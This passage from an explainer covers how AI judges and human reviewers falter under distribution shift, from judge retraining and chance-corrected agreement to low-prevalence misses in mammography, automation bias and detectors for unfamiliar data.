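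The gain from retraining is a cleaner measure because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges trained on strong models' answers graded such answers 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurately than judges trained on weak models' answers. The gain was at most 2 points with SFT alone and at least 4 points when training included DPO. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on weak models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers.

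The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers tested two of the judges. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong models' answers, and retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points. MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning, so the accuracy lost to a shift in responses probably varies by subject.

Training the old judge a little further on new answers takes fewer resources than training one from scratch. Singh and colleagues write that this largely removes the advantage of training from scratch, but their raw scores don't support that. With DPO on mathematics, further training raised the three judges' accuracy on strong models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

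New questions caused larger drops than new responses. Judges graded new answers both to questions from their training data and to questions they had never seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons on mathematics, the judge did worse on the unseen questions. The largest gap was 10.2 points, for Mistral Small, whose accuracy was 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. Before fine-tuning it had scored about 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. It may have remembered some of the correct answers to the familiar questions. Fine-tuning still nearly doubled its accuracy on unseen questions, but its accuracy on familiar ones overstates how well it would grade a new exam.

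*Divergent Paths* (2026) found a similar split when it trained a reward model to tell AI agents' successful runs from failed ones. On runs by an unfamiliar agent model, the reward model's AUROC averaged 0.795 when the training data came from one other model and 0.835 when it came from two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. More variety in the training data did not help with unfamiliar benchmarks, where the reward model did no better than an untrained version. A developer can therefore prepare a judge for new models by collecting answers from many existing ones, but may need examples from each new kind of task.

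These judges were small, and a large recent one can do much better. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded four leading models, including itself, on a test of factual recall, and three graduate students checked its verdicts. The students agreed with the judge 90–93% of the time for every model. The judge marked slightly more of each model's answers as complete than the students did, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, but ranked the four models in the same order. This shows that a judge doesn't necessarily fail on new models, and that checking its verdicts on each model separately is feasible. The same judge may be less accurate in mathematics, since checking recalled facts is probably easier than finding a flaw in an olympiad solution.

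### Selected samples and agreement by chance

Developers use some AI judges to classify replies as harmful or harmless, which helps them measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, or attempts to bypass its safeguards. Earlier validation studies found that such judges agreed closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreaks and found that they were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. A judge's accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply and on the subject of the request.

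However, another AI judge had already flagged every reply in this sample as harmful. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, so the researchers chose flagged replies to avoid wasting the labellers' time, and this removed the easy cases from the sample.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a first judge flags 45 of them along with 45 harmless ones. A second judge agrees with the first on the 910 unflagged replies. Among the 90 that the first judge flagged, it recognises all 45 harmful replies but clears only 9 of the harmless ones. It is right about 60% of those 90 replies but 96% of all replies, so the audit's near-chance accuracy doesn't describe ordinary use. The errors do matter to anyone who uses the number of flagged replies to estimate how many are harmful, because the second judge flags 81 when only 50 are harmful. A second judge is also a weak check on the first if both make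 the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the judges in the audit were almost unanimous but mostly wrong.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, since a judge that called every reply harmless would be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own share of "yes" and "no" verdicts but assigned them at random. The second judge says "harmful" 8.1% of the time, and 5% of cases are actually harmful, so chance agreement is 0.081 × 0.05 + 0.919 × 0.95, or 0.877. Kappa is then (0.959 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or 0.67, compared with 0 for the judge that calls everything harmless.

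In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied this measure to 21 judges, the newest from spring 2026. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, raw agreement ranged from 65% to 96% and kappa from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, for instance, had 67% agreement but a kappa of only 0.31. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, raw agreement was 79–85% and kappa 0.38–0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

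Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that small differences could move a judge several places, but the benchmarks also measure different abilities. MT-Bench tests whether a judge can predict which answer people will like, and JudgeBench tests whether it can detect which one is wrong. A judge can also be consistent but biased, as Qwen 3 8B was. It almost always repeated its verdict when it graded the same pair again, yet it chose the response in one position 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have done so 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models to make the comparison fair, so those models may judge better in normal use.

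Layout can affect verdicts too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that rewrites responses and checks whether a judge's verdict changes when it should. The paper tests four judges. When only the blank lines, spacing or indentation of student essays changed, the judges gave the expected score on average 35%, 40% or 52.5% of the time, depending on the change. The paper concludes that formatting changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does, but the evidence is weak. The test used ten essays, and judges that received an unchanged essay again gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so much of the apparent effect of formatting may be random variation. On a set of questions about misuse, the judges were more reliable with new formatting than with paraphrases. The software is still useful because rescoring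 an unchanged copy is an easy way to measure how much a judge's scores vary by themselves.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, simple algebra can recover the true success rate from the share of answers that the judge accepts. This is the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

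*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Suppose a new model is also right half the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 without anyone noticing.

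| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's actual specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of answers the judge accepts | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected rate, assuming specificity of 0.7 | 50% | 67% |
| Corrected rate, using actual specificity | 50% | 50% |

The models are equally good, but the raw scores put the new one 10 points ahead, and the outdated correction puts it 17 points ahead. When specificity falls, the outdated correction inflates the corrected rate by (fall in specificity × share of wrong answers) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where the divisor uses the old values. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 17 points. The error is larger if the judge was already weak, because the divisor is smaller. Grading more answers doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the inflated 67%.

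Fiedler found this failure in real data, on biology questions where his judge was much better at grading one model than the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model lower with high confidence. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also graded one model's biology answers better than the other's, scoring 0.53 and 0.18 on Fiedler's scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In his simulations, when a judge scored 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the correction moved the comparison further from the truth.

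Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could change a judge's error rates. They suggest measuring and correcting for these rates separately in each group, such as short and long responses. This works for differences a developer thinks to record, but a new model may differ in ways nobody has listed.

### What fresh human labels buy

People can check the judge directly by grading some of the new model's answers and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose they grade 200 answers and find 100 wrong, of which the judge rejected only 50. That puts the judge's specificity at 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so a fall from 0.7 is easy to detect. But if the new model is right 90% of the time, 200 answers will include only about 20 wrong ones. The margin then grows to 22 points, and the same fall could be due to chance. Collecting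 100 wrong answers from this model would take about 1,000 labels.

The labels also give an estimate of the success rate that doesn't depend on the judge, and this estimate is often the better one. With 200 labels and a true rate of 50%, the human labels alone have a margin of error of about 7 points. Using them to correct the original judge gives a margin of 9 points by Lee and colleagues' formula, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of further answers. For the judge whose specificity has fallen to 0.5, the margin is 14 points. The correction is right on average once the error rates are up to date, but with that judge, a developer would do better to report only the human results.

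An accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. Reaching that margin without a judge would take about 355 human labels. At a true rate of 50%, and with sensitivity equal to specificity, the judge helps only if both exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to help. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Other statistical methods also combine human labels with a judge's verdicts, and some give intervals that stay valid under certain shifts, but these methods still need some human labels.

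The labelling has to be repeated for each new model or subject, and retraining a judge takes far more labels than checking it. Singh and colleagues could build 70,000 training pairs because their questions had answer keys, but essays and advice don't have them. For the safety audit, the researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid others to label 4,272 more.

Human labels can also be unreliable. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked a judge that decided whether a model had kept to its position under challenge or given in. Two people labelled the same 30 responses, and agreement (kappa) was 0.40 between them and 0.41 to 0.47 between each person and the judge. Thirty responses are too few to rank people against the judge, but the low agreement suggests that many of these cases had no clear answer. To tell whether a disagreement is due to judge error, a developer therefore needs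 at least two people to label some of the same answers.

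## When can people judge unfamiliar or rare cases well?

Developers rely on people to label test cases, check AI judges and inspect doorsteps. People, like AI judges, can make mistakes on cases that differ from those they learned from. Some people become excellent judges with experience, while others only become more confident.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when skilled intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors professionals make when they trust their intuition. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a person sees that a situation resembles earlier ones and recalls the answer from memory. It deserves trust only when the situation contains valid cues, meaning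 features with a stable relation to the outcome, and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Some neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasters fail the first condition. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because such events are too complex to predict. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fail the second condition. There may well be signs that the building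 is about to collapse, but nobody has fought enough such fires to learn them.

Rare and novel cases usually fail the second condition too, so a person can be expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

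Confidence is a poor guide to where a person's expertise ends, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together, even if the information is flimsy. Experts can often tell that a case is odd, as when a physician realises that the symptoms match no familiar illness and starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Recognising an odd case only requires knowing what ordinary cases look like, but experts would need feedback on similar odd cases to know whether their verdict is right.

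The two conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Nobody could be sure that political experts would do so badly until Tetlock checked, and people may call a field regular simply because its experts succeed. A record of correct verdicts is better evidence of good judgment than confidence or seniority, though it can also mislead.

### Kind and wicked environments

In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the usual symptoms appeared. He believed that the disease could be detected from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. He was always right, because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) takes the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas.

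Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, distinguishes kind learning environments, where people receive accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. He gives the example of a physician who had plenty of practice and clear feedback that was worthless because his examination caused the outcome he predicted. A wicked environment can make people more confident in wrong judgements.

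The 2015 paper gives a more general account, in which people learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, the target setting. Errors arise when the two don't match. Hogarth and colleagues list six possibilities and illustrate them with a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates.

| Learning and target settings | The manager's situation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
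| The same apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks some target cases | The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because the company didn't hire them | Wicked |
| The target setting lacks some cases from the learning setting | Candidates with high scores no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| The settings overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | The people hired get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, that improves their performance | Wicked |
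| The settings have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

This is distribution shift with a person in place of the model. The learning setting corresponds to the reference data, and more practice in that setting can't correct a systematic mismatch. The typhoid physician belongs in the fifth row. He learned from patients he had touched, but his predictions were supposed to be about illnesses they already had. He could have discovered his error by making some predictions without touching the patient.

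The third row is probably the most common problem for people who check other people's or machines' work. If a delivery company sends inspectors only to doorsteps its checker has rejected, they will never find the parcels it wrongly accepted, and an automated system that learns from their reports won't learn about those mistakes either. Cancer screening has a similar imbalance. When a radiologist calls a woman back for tests, the results soon show whether the suspicion was right. If the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer may not be found until a later screening, and the radiologist may never hear about it.

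Classifying an environment as kind or wicked doesn't measure how bad a mismatch is. Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions can be worse in a kind environment with a lot of random error than in a mildly wicked one.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

About 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether this rarity itself makes specialists miss cancers. They selected 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers, but some of the images were taken one or two years before the diagnosis. A radiologist had judged those images normal at the time, and the cancer was visible only in retrospect. The women in the normal group had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years after their mammograms.

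Over nine months, the researchers added the 100 cases, under invented names, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Each case went to one radiologist. The extra cancers raised prevalence only to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

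| | Clinic (about 1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference in misses, but it could explain the difference in false positives. The clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible to trained people who were looking for them.

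The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and Evans and colleagues explain why they couldn't isolate its effect. If they had added enough cancers to the clinic to reach even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed immediately, and a laboratory test at 1% would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But motivation was not the only other difference. A false positive in the laboratory did no harm because there was no patient to frighten or send for a biopsy, and this alone could have made readers more willing to report cancer.

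Experiments that change only prevalence help fill this gap. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites one in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for letters, weapons in luggage and hazards on the road. Rarity therefore probably caused a good part of the 18-point difference in the clinic study, but that study can't show how much.

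### Why rarity raises the miss rate

According to the model that Kunar and colleagues describe, people stop searching sooner when targets become rare, and they demand stronger evidence before they say "yes". Their underlying ability to tell targets from other cases usually stays the same.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, shows how much evidence a person should demand. Suppose that a reader's impression of a mammogram is a number x, and that higher values suggest cancer. Let π be the prevalence, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, each compared with the cost of a correct verdict. The reader should report a case when the expected cost of clearing it is higher than that of reporting it:

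P(cancer | x) × C_FN > P(normal | x) × C_FP

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the strength of the evidence, which is how much more likely the impression is from a cancer than from a normal case:

p(x | cancer) / p(x | normal) > β, where β = [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FP / C_FN]

If x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the averages are 0 for normal cases and d′ for cancers, then the best threshold is

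x* = d′/2 + (ln β) / d′

The distance d′ measures how well the reader can tell the groups apart. For a reader with d′ = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false positives | Best threshold x* | Cancers missed | Normal cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 99 | −1.3 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

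If missing a cancer is as bad as wrongly reporting one, the best policy at 1% prevalence misses 90% of cancers. Among 10,000 mammograms, 100 of which show cancer, the reader would miss 90 cancers and wrongly report about 5 normal cases, making about 95 errors. With the threshold that was best at 50% prevalence, the reader would miss only 16 cancers but wrongly report almost 1,600 normal cases. Evans and colleagues make the same point with flying saucers, which a sensible person would report only on very good evidence.

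The lower threshold becomes the better choice if a miss is as harmful as 99 false positives. The strict threshold then does as much total harm as about 8,900 false positives, compared with about 3,100 for the lower one. If the relative harm of the two errors is fixed, the best threshold rises as prevalence falls, so a higher miss rate in the clinic isn't a mistake in itself. The mistake is using a threshold that is too high for the actual harm of each error, such as one suited to everyday life, where overlooking something rare seldom kills anyone.

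A higher threshold may not fully explain the results from the clinic. On the same assumptions, the laboratory figures imply a d′ of about 1.8. If the threshold had risen only enough to cut false positives from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%. Earlier stopping could account for the rest of the rise to 30%, since readers miss cancers in parts of the image they haven't examined. Interruptions, other features of clinical work and chance could also have contributed. With only 50 normal cases, the clinic's true false-positive rate could have been as low as 11%, and a threshold high enough to produce that rate would by itself raise misses to about 29%.

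### Learning about rare events from experience

The best threshold depends on how common the target is, so a judge needs some idea of this. People who learn it only from their own experience often behave as if rare events were rarer than they are.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the probabilities. The other half learned them by pressing two buttons, each of which produced a random outcome from one gamble, as often as they liked before choosing. When the choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points, 36% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 88% of the button-pressers, who gave less weight to the 20% chance of getting nothing. The difference reversed when the rare event was a prize. Offered a 2.5% chance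 of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of the readers chose the 32-point gamble, compared with 12% of the button-pressers. Across six such problems, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points.

The main reason is that small samples tend to contain too few rare events. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. They should see it twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. The students also gave more weight to recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event.

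Later studies found a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) estimated an average difference of 9.7 points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the first example, and almost zero on the same measure when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained even when experimenters had almost eliminated sampling error.

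These experiments tested choices between gambles rather than judgments of cases, and they counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare. The results also apply less directly to radiologists, who know the published cancer rates, than to people without such figures. For example, an inspector who has checked 500 deliveries has probably never seen a dog take a parcel, and may not think to look for tooth marks.

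### When an AI assistant misses the cancer

A person who works with an AI system has to judge the system as well as the case. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the system is wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many of the system's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

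The readers' eyes also paused on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The prompts may not account for all 32 points. On the 14 cancer-free cases in the test set that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They said "no" more often to both groups of cases, as they would have if they had simply become stricter by the second round. A control group that read the cases twice without AI could have shown how much of the change was due to the prompts.

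Other experiments do support automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In Hogarth's terms, the radiologists learned to trust the system in one setting and relied on it in another.

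These figures describe cases that the AI gets wrong, which are a minority in ordinary use. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately overall with AI support. An AI can therefore improve average accuracy and still make people worse at finding the cancers it misses. People also don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person.

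Making the AI flag more cases would reduce its misses but increase reading time. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers in the British study took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. Hall also reports a warning from the radiologist Paola Clauser that people used to a good system may not notice when a software update changes its accuracy. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

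### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several remedies work by lowering people's threshold for saying that a target is present. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which people searched through long blocks with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with frequent targets and accurate feedback. They became more willing to say "yes" and stayed so when targets became rare again, apparently because the bursts led them to expect more targets than there were.

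Kunar and colleagues got a similar result by misleading people more directly. They told students who were searching mammograms for cancer that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. The students then missed fewer cancers but produced more false positives, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without it didn't change measurably. False feedback about both kinds of error raised false positives without reducing misses. Emphasising the medical importance of the task did reduce misses, but the students had no medical training, and radiologists presumably already know the task is important.

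Slowing people down hasn't helped, according to Kunar and colleagues' review of earlier work. Showing people where they have looked hasn't helped either. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports a benefit in only one of six experiments, and the benefit disappeared in a near-exact repeat of that experiment.

A second reader helps. If two readers each miss 30% of cancers independently, and either can call a patient back, together they miss 9%. But their false-positive rate rises from 20% to 36% unless someone settles their disagreements. In practice, readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the gain is smaller.

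How an AI system presents its verdict can also matter. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed students mammograms with a written message beside every image or only beside those the computer flagged as suspicious. The students relied too much on the computer in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely") and appeared only beside flagged images.

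Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases into ordinary work as an audit. Because the correct verdicts are already known, a hospital could measure its readers' misses under real conditions. Known cases can also serve as training if people receive feedback on them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that scattering such cases through a search for rare letters reduced misses. However, the method may offer little beyond a second reader for raising sensitivity in screening, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no improvement over double screening.

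Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on which targets they inserted. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often among the known cases. Eye tracking showed that they had learned to direct their attention towards that letter's features, rather than lowering their threshold or examining more of the display. A hospital that inserts common kinds of tumour may therefore make its readers better at finding those kinds but not much better at finding unusual ones, and it can't insert a kind that nobody has yet identified.

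## How can one detect that a case or a batch is unfamiliar?

People can prepare test cases only for situations they have identified, but software can compare new cases with the reference data and raise an alarm when they look different. It can compare a whole batch, such as all the doorstep pictures from December, or a single picture. Shift is easier to detect in a batch because small differences add up over many cases. However, a few strange pictures among thousands hardly affect the batch's result, so finding them requires scoring each picture.

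### Testing a batch

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The analyst calculates how different the sets are, then the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the analyst concludes that the distribution has changed.

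Standard tests work well for one measurement, such as brightness, but a picture has far too many pixels to test them one by one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a method that trains a classifier to find the differences:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and current pictures, say 1,000 of each, and label each picture with the set it comes from.
2. Shuffle them and split them at random into 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.
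3. Train a classifier to predict from a picture which set it belongs to.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the 1,000 test pictures.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would give.

If nothing has changed, the accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)), where n is the number of test pictures. For 1,000 pictures this is 1.6 percentage points, so chance would produce an accuracy above 52.6% only 5% of the time. An accuracy of 55% has a p-value below 0.001. Nobody has to visit a doorstep to label the pictures, because the labels record only which set each picture comes from.

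The result depends heavily on batch size. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy at telling the sets apart is 55%, the test detects the shift 94% of the time with 1,000 test pictures but only 26% of the time with 100. A small batch that passes is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. With a million test pictures, an accuracy of 50.1% would be statistically significant, though a difference that small may not matter.

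*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests on many simulated shifts in two sets of small images. The classifier test detected 21% of the shifts from 100 new images and 67% from 10,000. The best method, which compared the distribution of the outputs of the model already in service before and after the shift, detected 47% and 79%. Shifts that affected only 10% of the images were hard to detect by any method. A delivery company could apply the best method by comparing the checker's scores in September and December. If 30% of the September scores but 45% of the December scores are below 0.6, the gap at 0.6 is 15 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest such gap at any score and converts it into a p-value.

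The classifier test has the advantage of showing what has changed, because an analyst can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the new set. Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The test found a difference, which did not reduce accuracy. Many of the most distinctive images were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set.

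### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

Tests on inputs respond to any difference, whether or not it affects accuracy. In another experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The tests detected the shift easily, but the model's accuracy didn't fall.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer detectors. The researchers tested 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts, in batches of 128 cases, using models that make predictions from tables. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the shifts were. In one of the other seven, a dataset about people's incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch.

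The researchers' own detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on familiar labelled cases. The retrained model stays more accurate on the familiar cases when the new batch is unfamiliar, because the two aims then conflict less. This detector raised no alarm on the income data and had the best overall balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. But it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches from a hospital dataset, even though accuracy there had risen by 2.3 points. The comparison may also overstate its performance, because the researchers tuned one setting for each dataset using known shifted cases, although a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

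Nguyen and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy falls when more cases fall in the region where the model makes mistakes, but the detector responds to changes everywhere. Suppose the checker makes mistakes only on dark pictures. A change from sunny to cloudy days alters the inputs without affecting its accuracy. A detector without information about where the mistakes occur may respond to this change as it would to the arrival of winter evenings, which lowers accuracy by bringing more dark pictures. Estimating how much a shift lowers accuracy is a separate problem.

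Concept shift causes the opposite error. After a change such as the delivery company's porch rule, every test on the pictures will still pass, and only new labels can reveal the change. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) describes separate tests for changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them, for when labelled cases from the new conditions are scarce.

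Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a faulty database operation has replaced some people's activity with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for repairing the database.

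### Scoring a single case

A detector for single cases scores each case and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags only a small share of familiar cases, such as 5%.

The simplest score uses the model's own confidence:

u(x) = 1 − max p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to verdict y, and the maximum is over all possible verdicts. If the checker is 97% confident that a parcel arrived, the score is 0.03. The score takes almost no extra computation, but a model can be very confident about cases far from its training data. Many classifiers add weighted features to get a number z, then convert it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that a bright rectangle on the mat usually gives a z of 2, or 88% confidence. If a headlight shines into the camera and makes the feature five times as strong, z rises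 to 10 and confidence to 99.995%, even though the picture is unlike any the checker has learned from.

Distance scores instead measure how far a case is from the training examples. They normally use the model's internal representation, h(x), which is the list of numbers that the model calculates from a picture before reaching a verdict. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

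Here μ is the average representation of the training examples, and Σ, their covariance matrix, describes how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose one number measures brightness and another the sharpness of shadows, with a correlation of 0.9. A picture that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An equally bright picture whose shadows are two standard deviations less sharp than average has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is rare.

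The formula works best when the training examples form a single bell-shaped cloud. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training examples. Both scores miss differences that the model's representation leaves out. If the checker's training didn't require it to distinguish cardboard from wood, a wooden crate may score much like an ordinary parcel.

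Disagreement scores use an ensemble, a group of K models trained separately for the same task:

v(x) = (1/K) Σ (pₖ(x) − p̄(x))²

Here pₖ(x) is the probability from model k, and p̄(x) is the average. If five models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.108. If all five give 0.6, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. Separately trained models often agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data doesn't determine the answer. But models trained on the same data can learn the same misleading shortcut and agree on a wrong answer.

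### Why most alarms can be false

When unfamiliar cases are rare, even a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of familiar cases will produce mostly false alarms. If one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector examines 100,000 cases, it would correctly flag about 95 unfamiliar cases and wrongly flag about 4,995 familiar ones, so only about 2% of the flagged cases would be unfamiliar.

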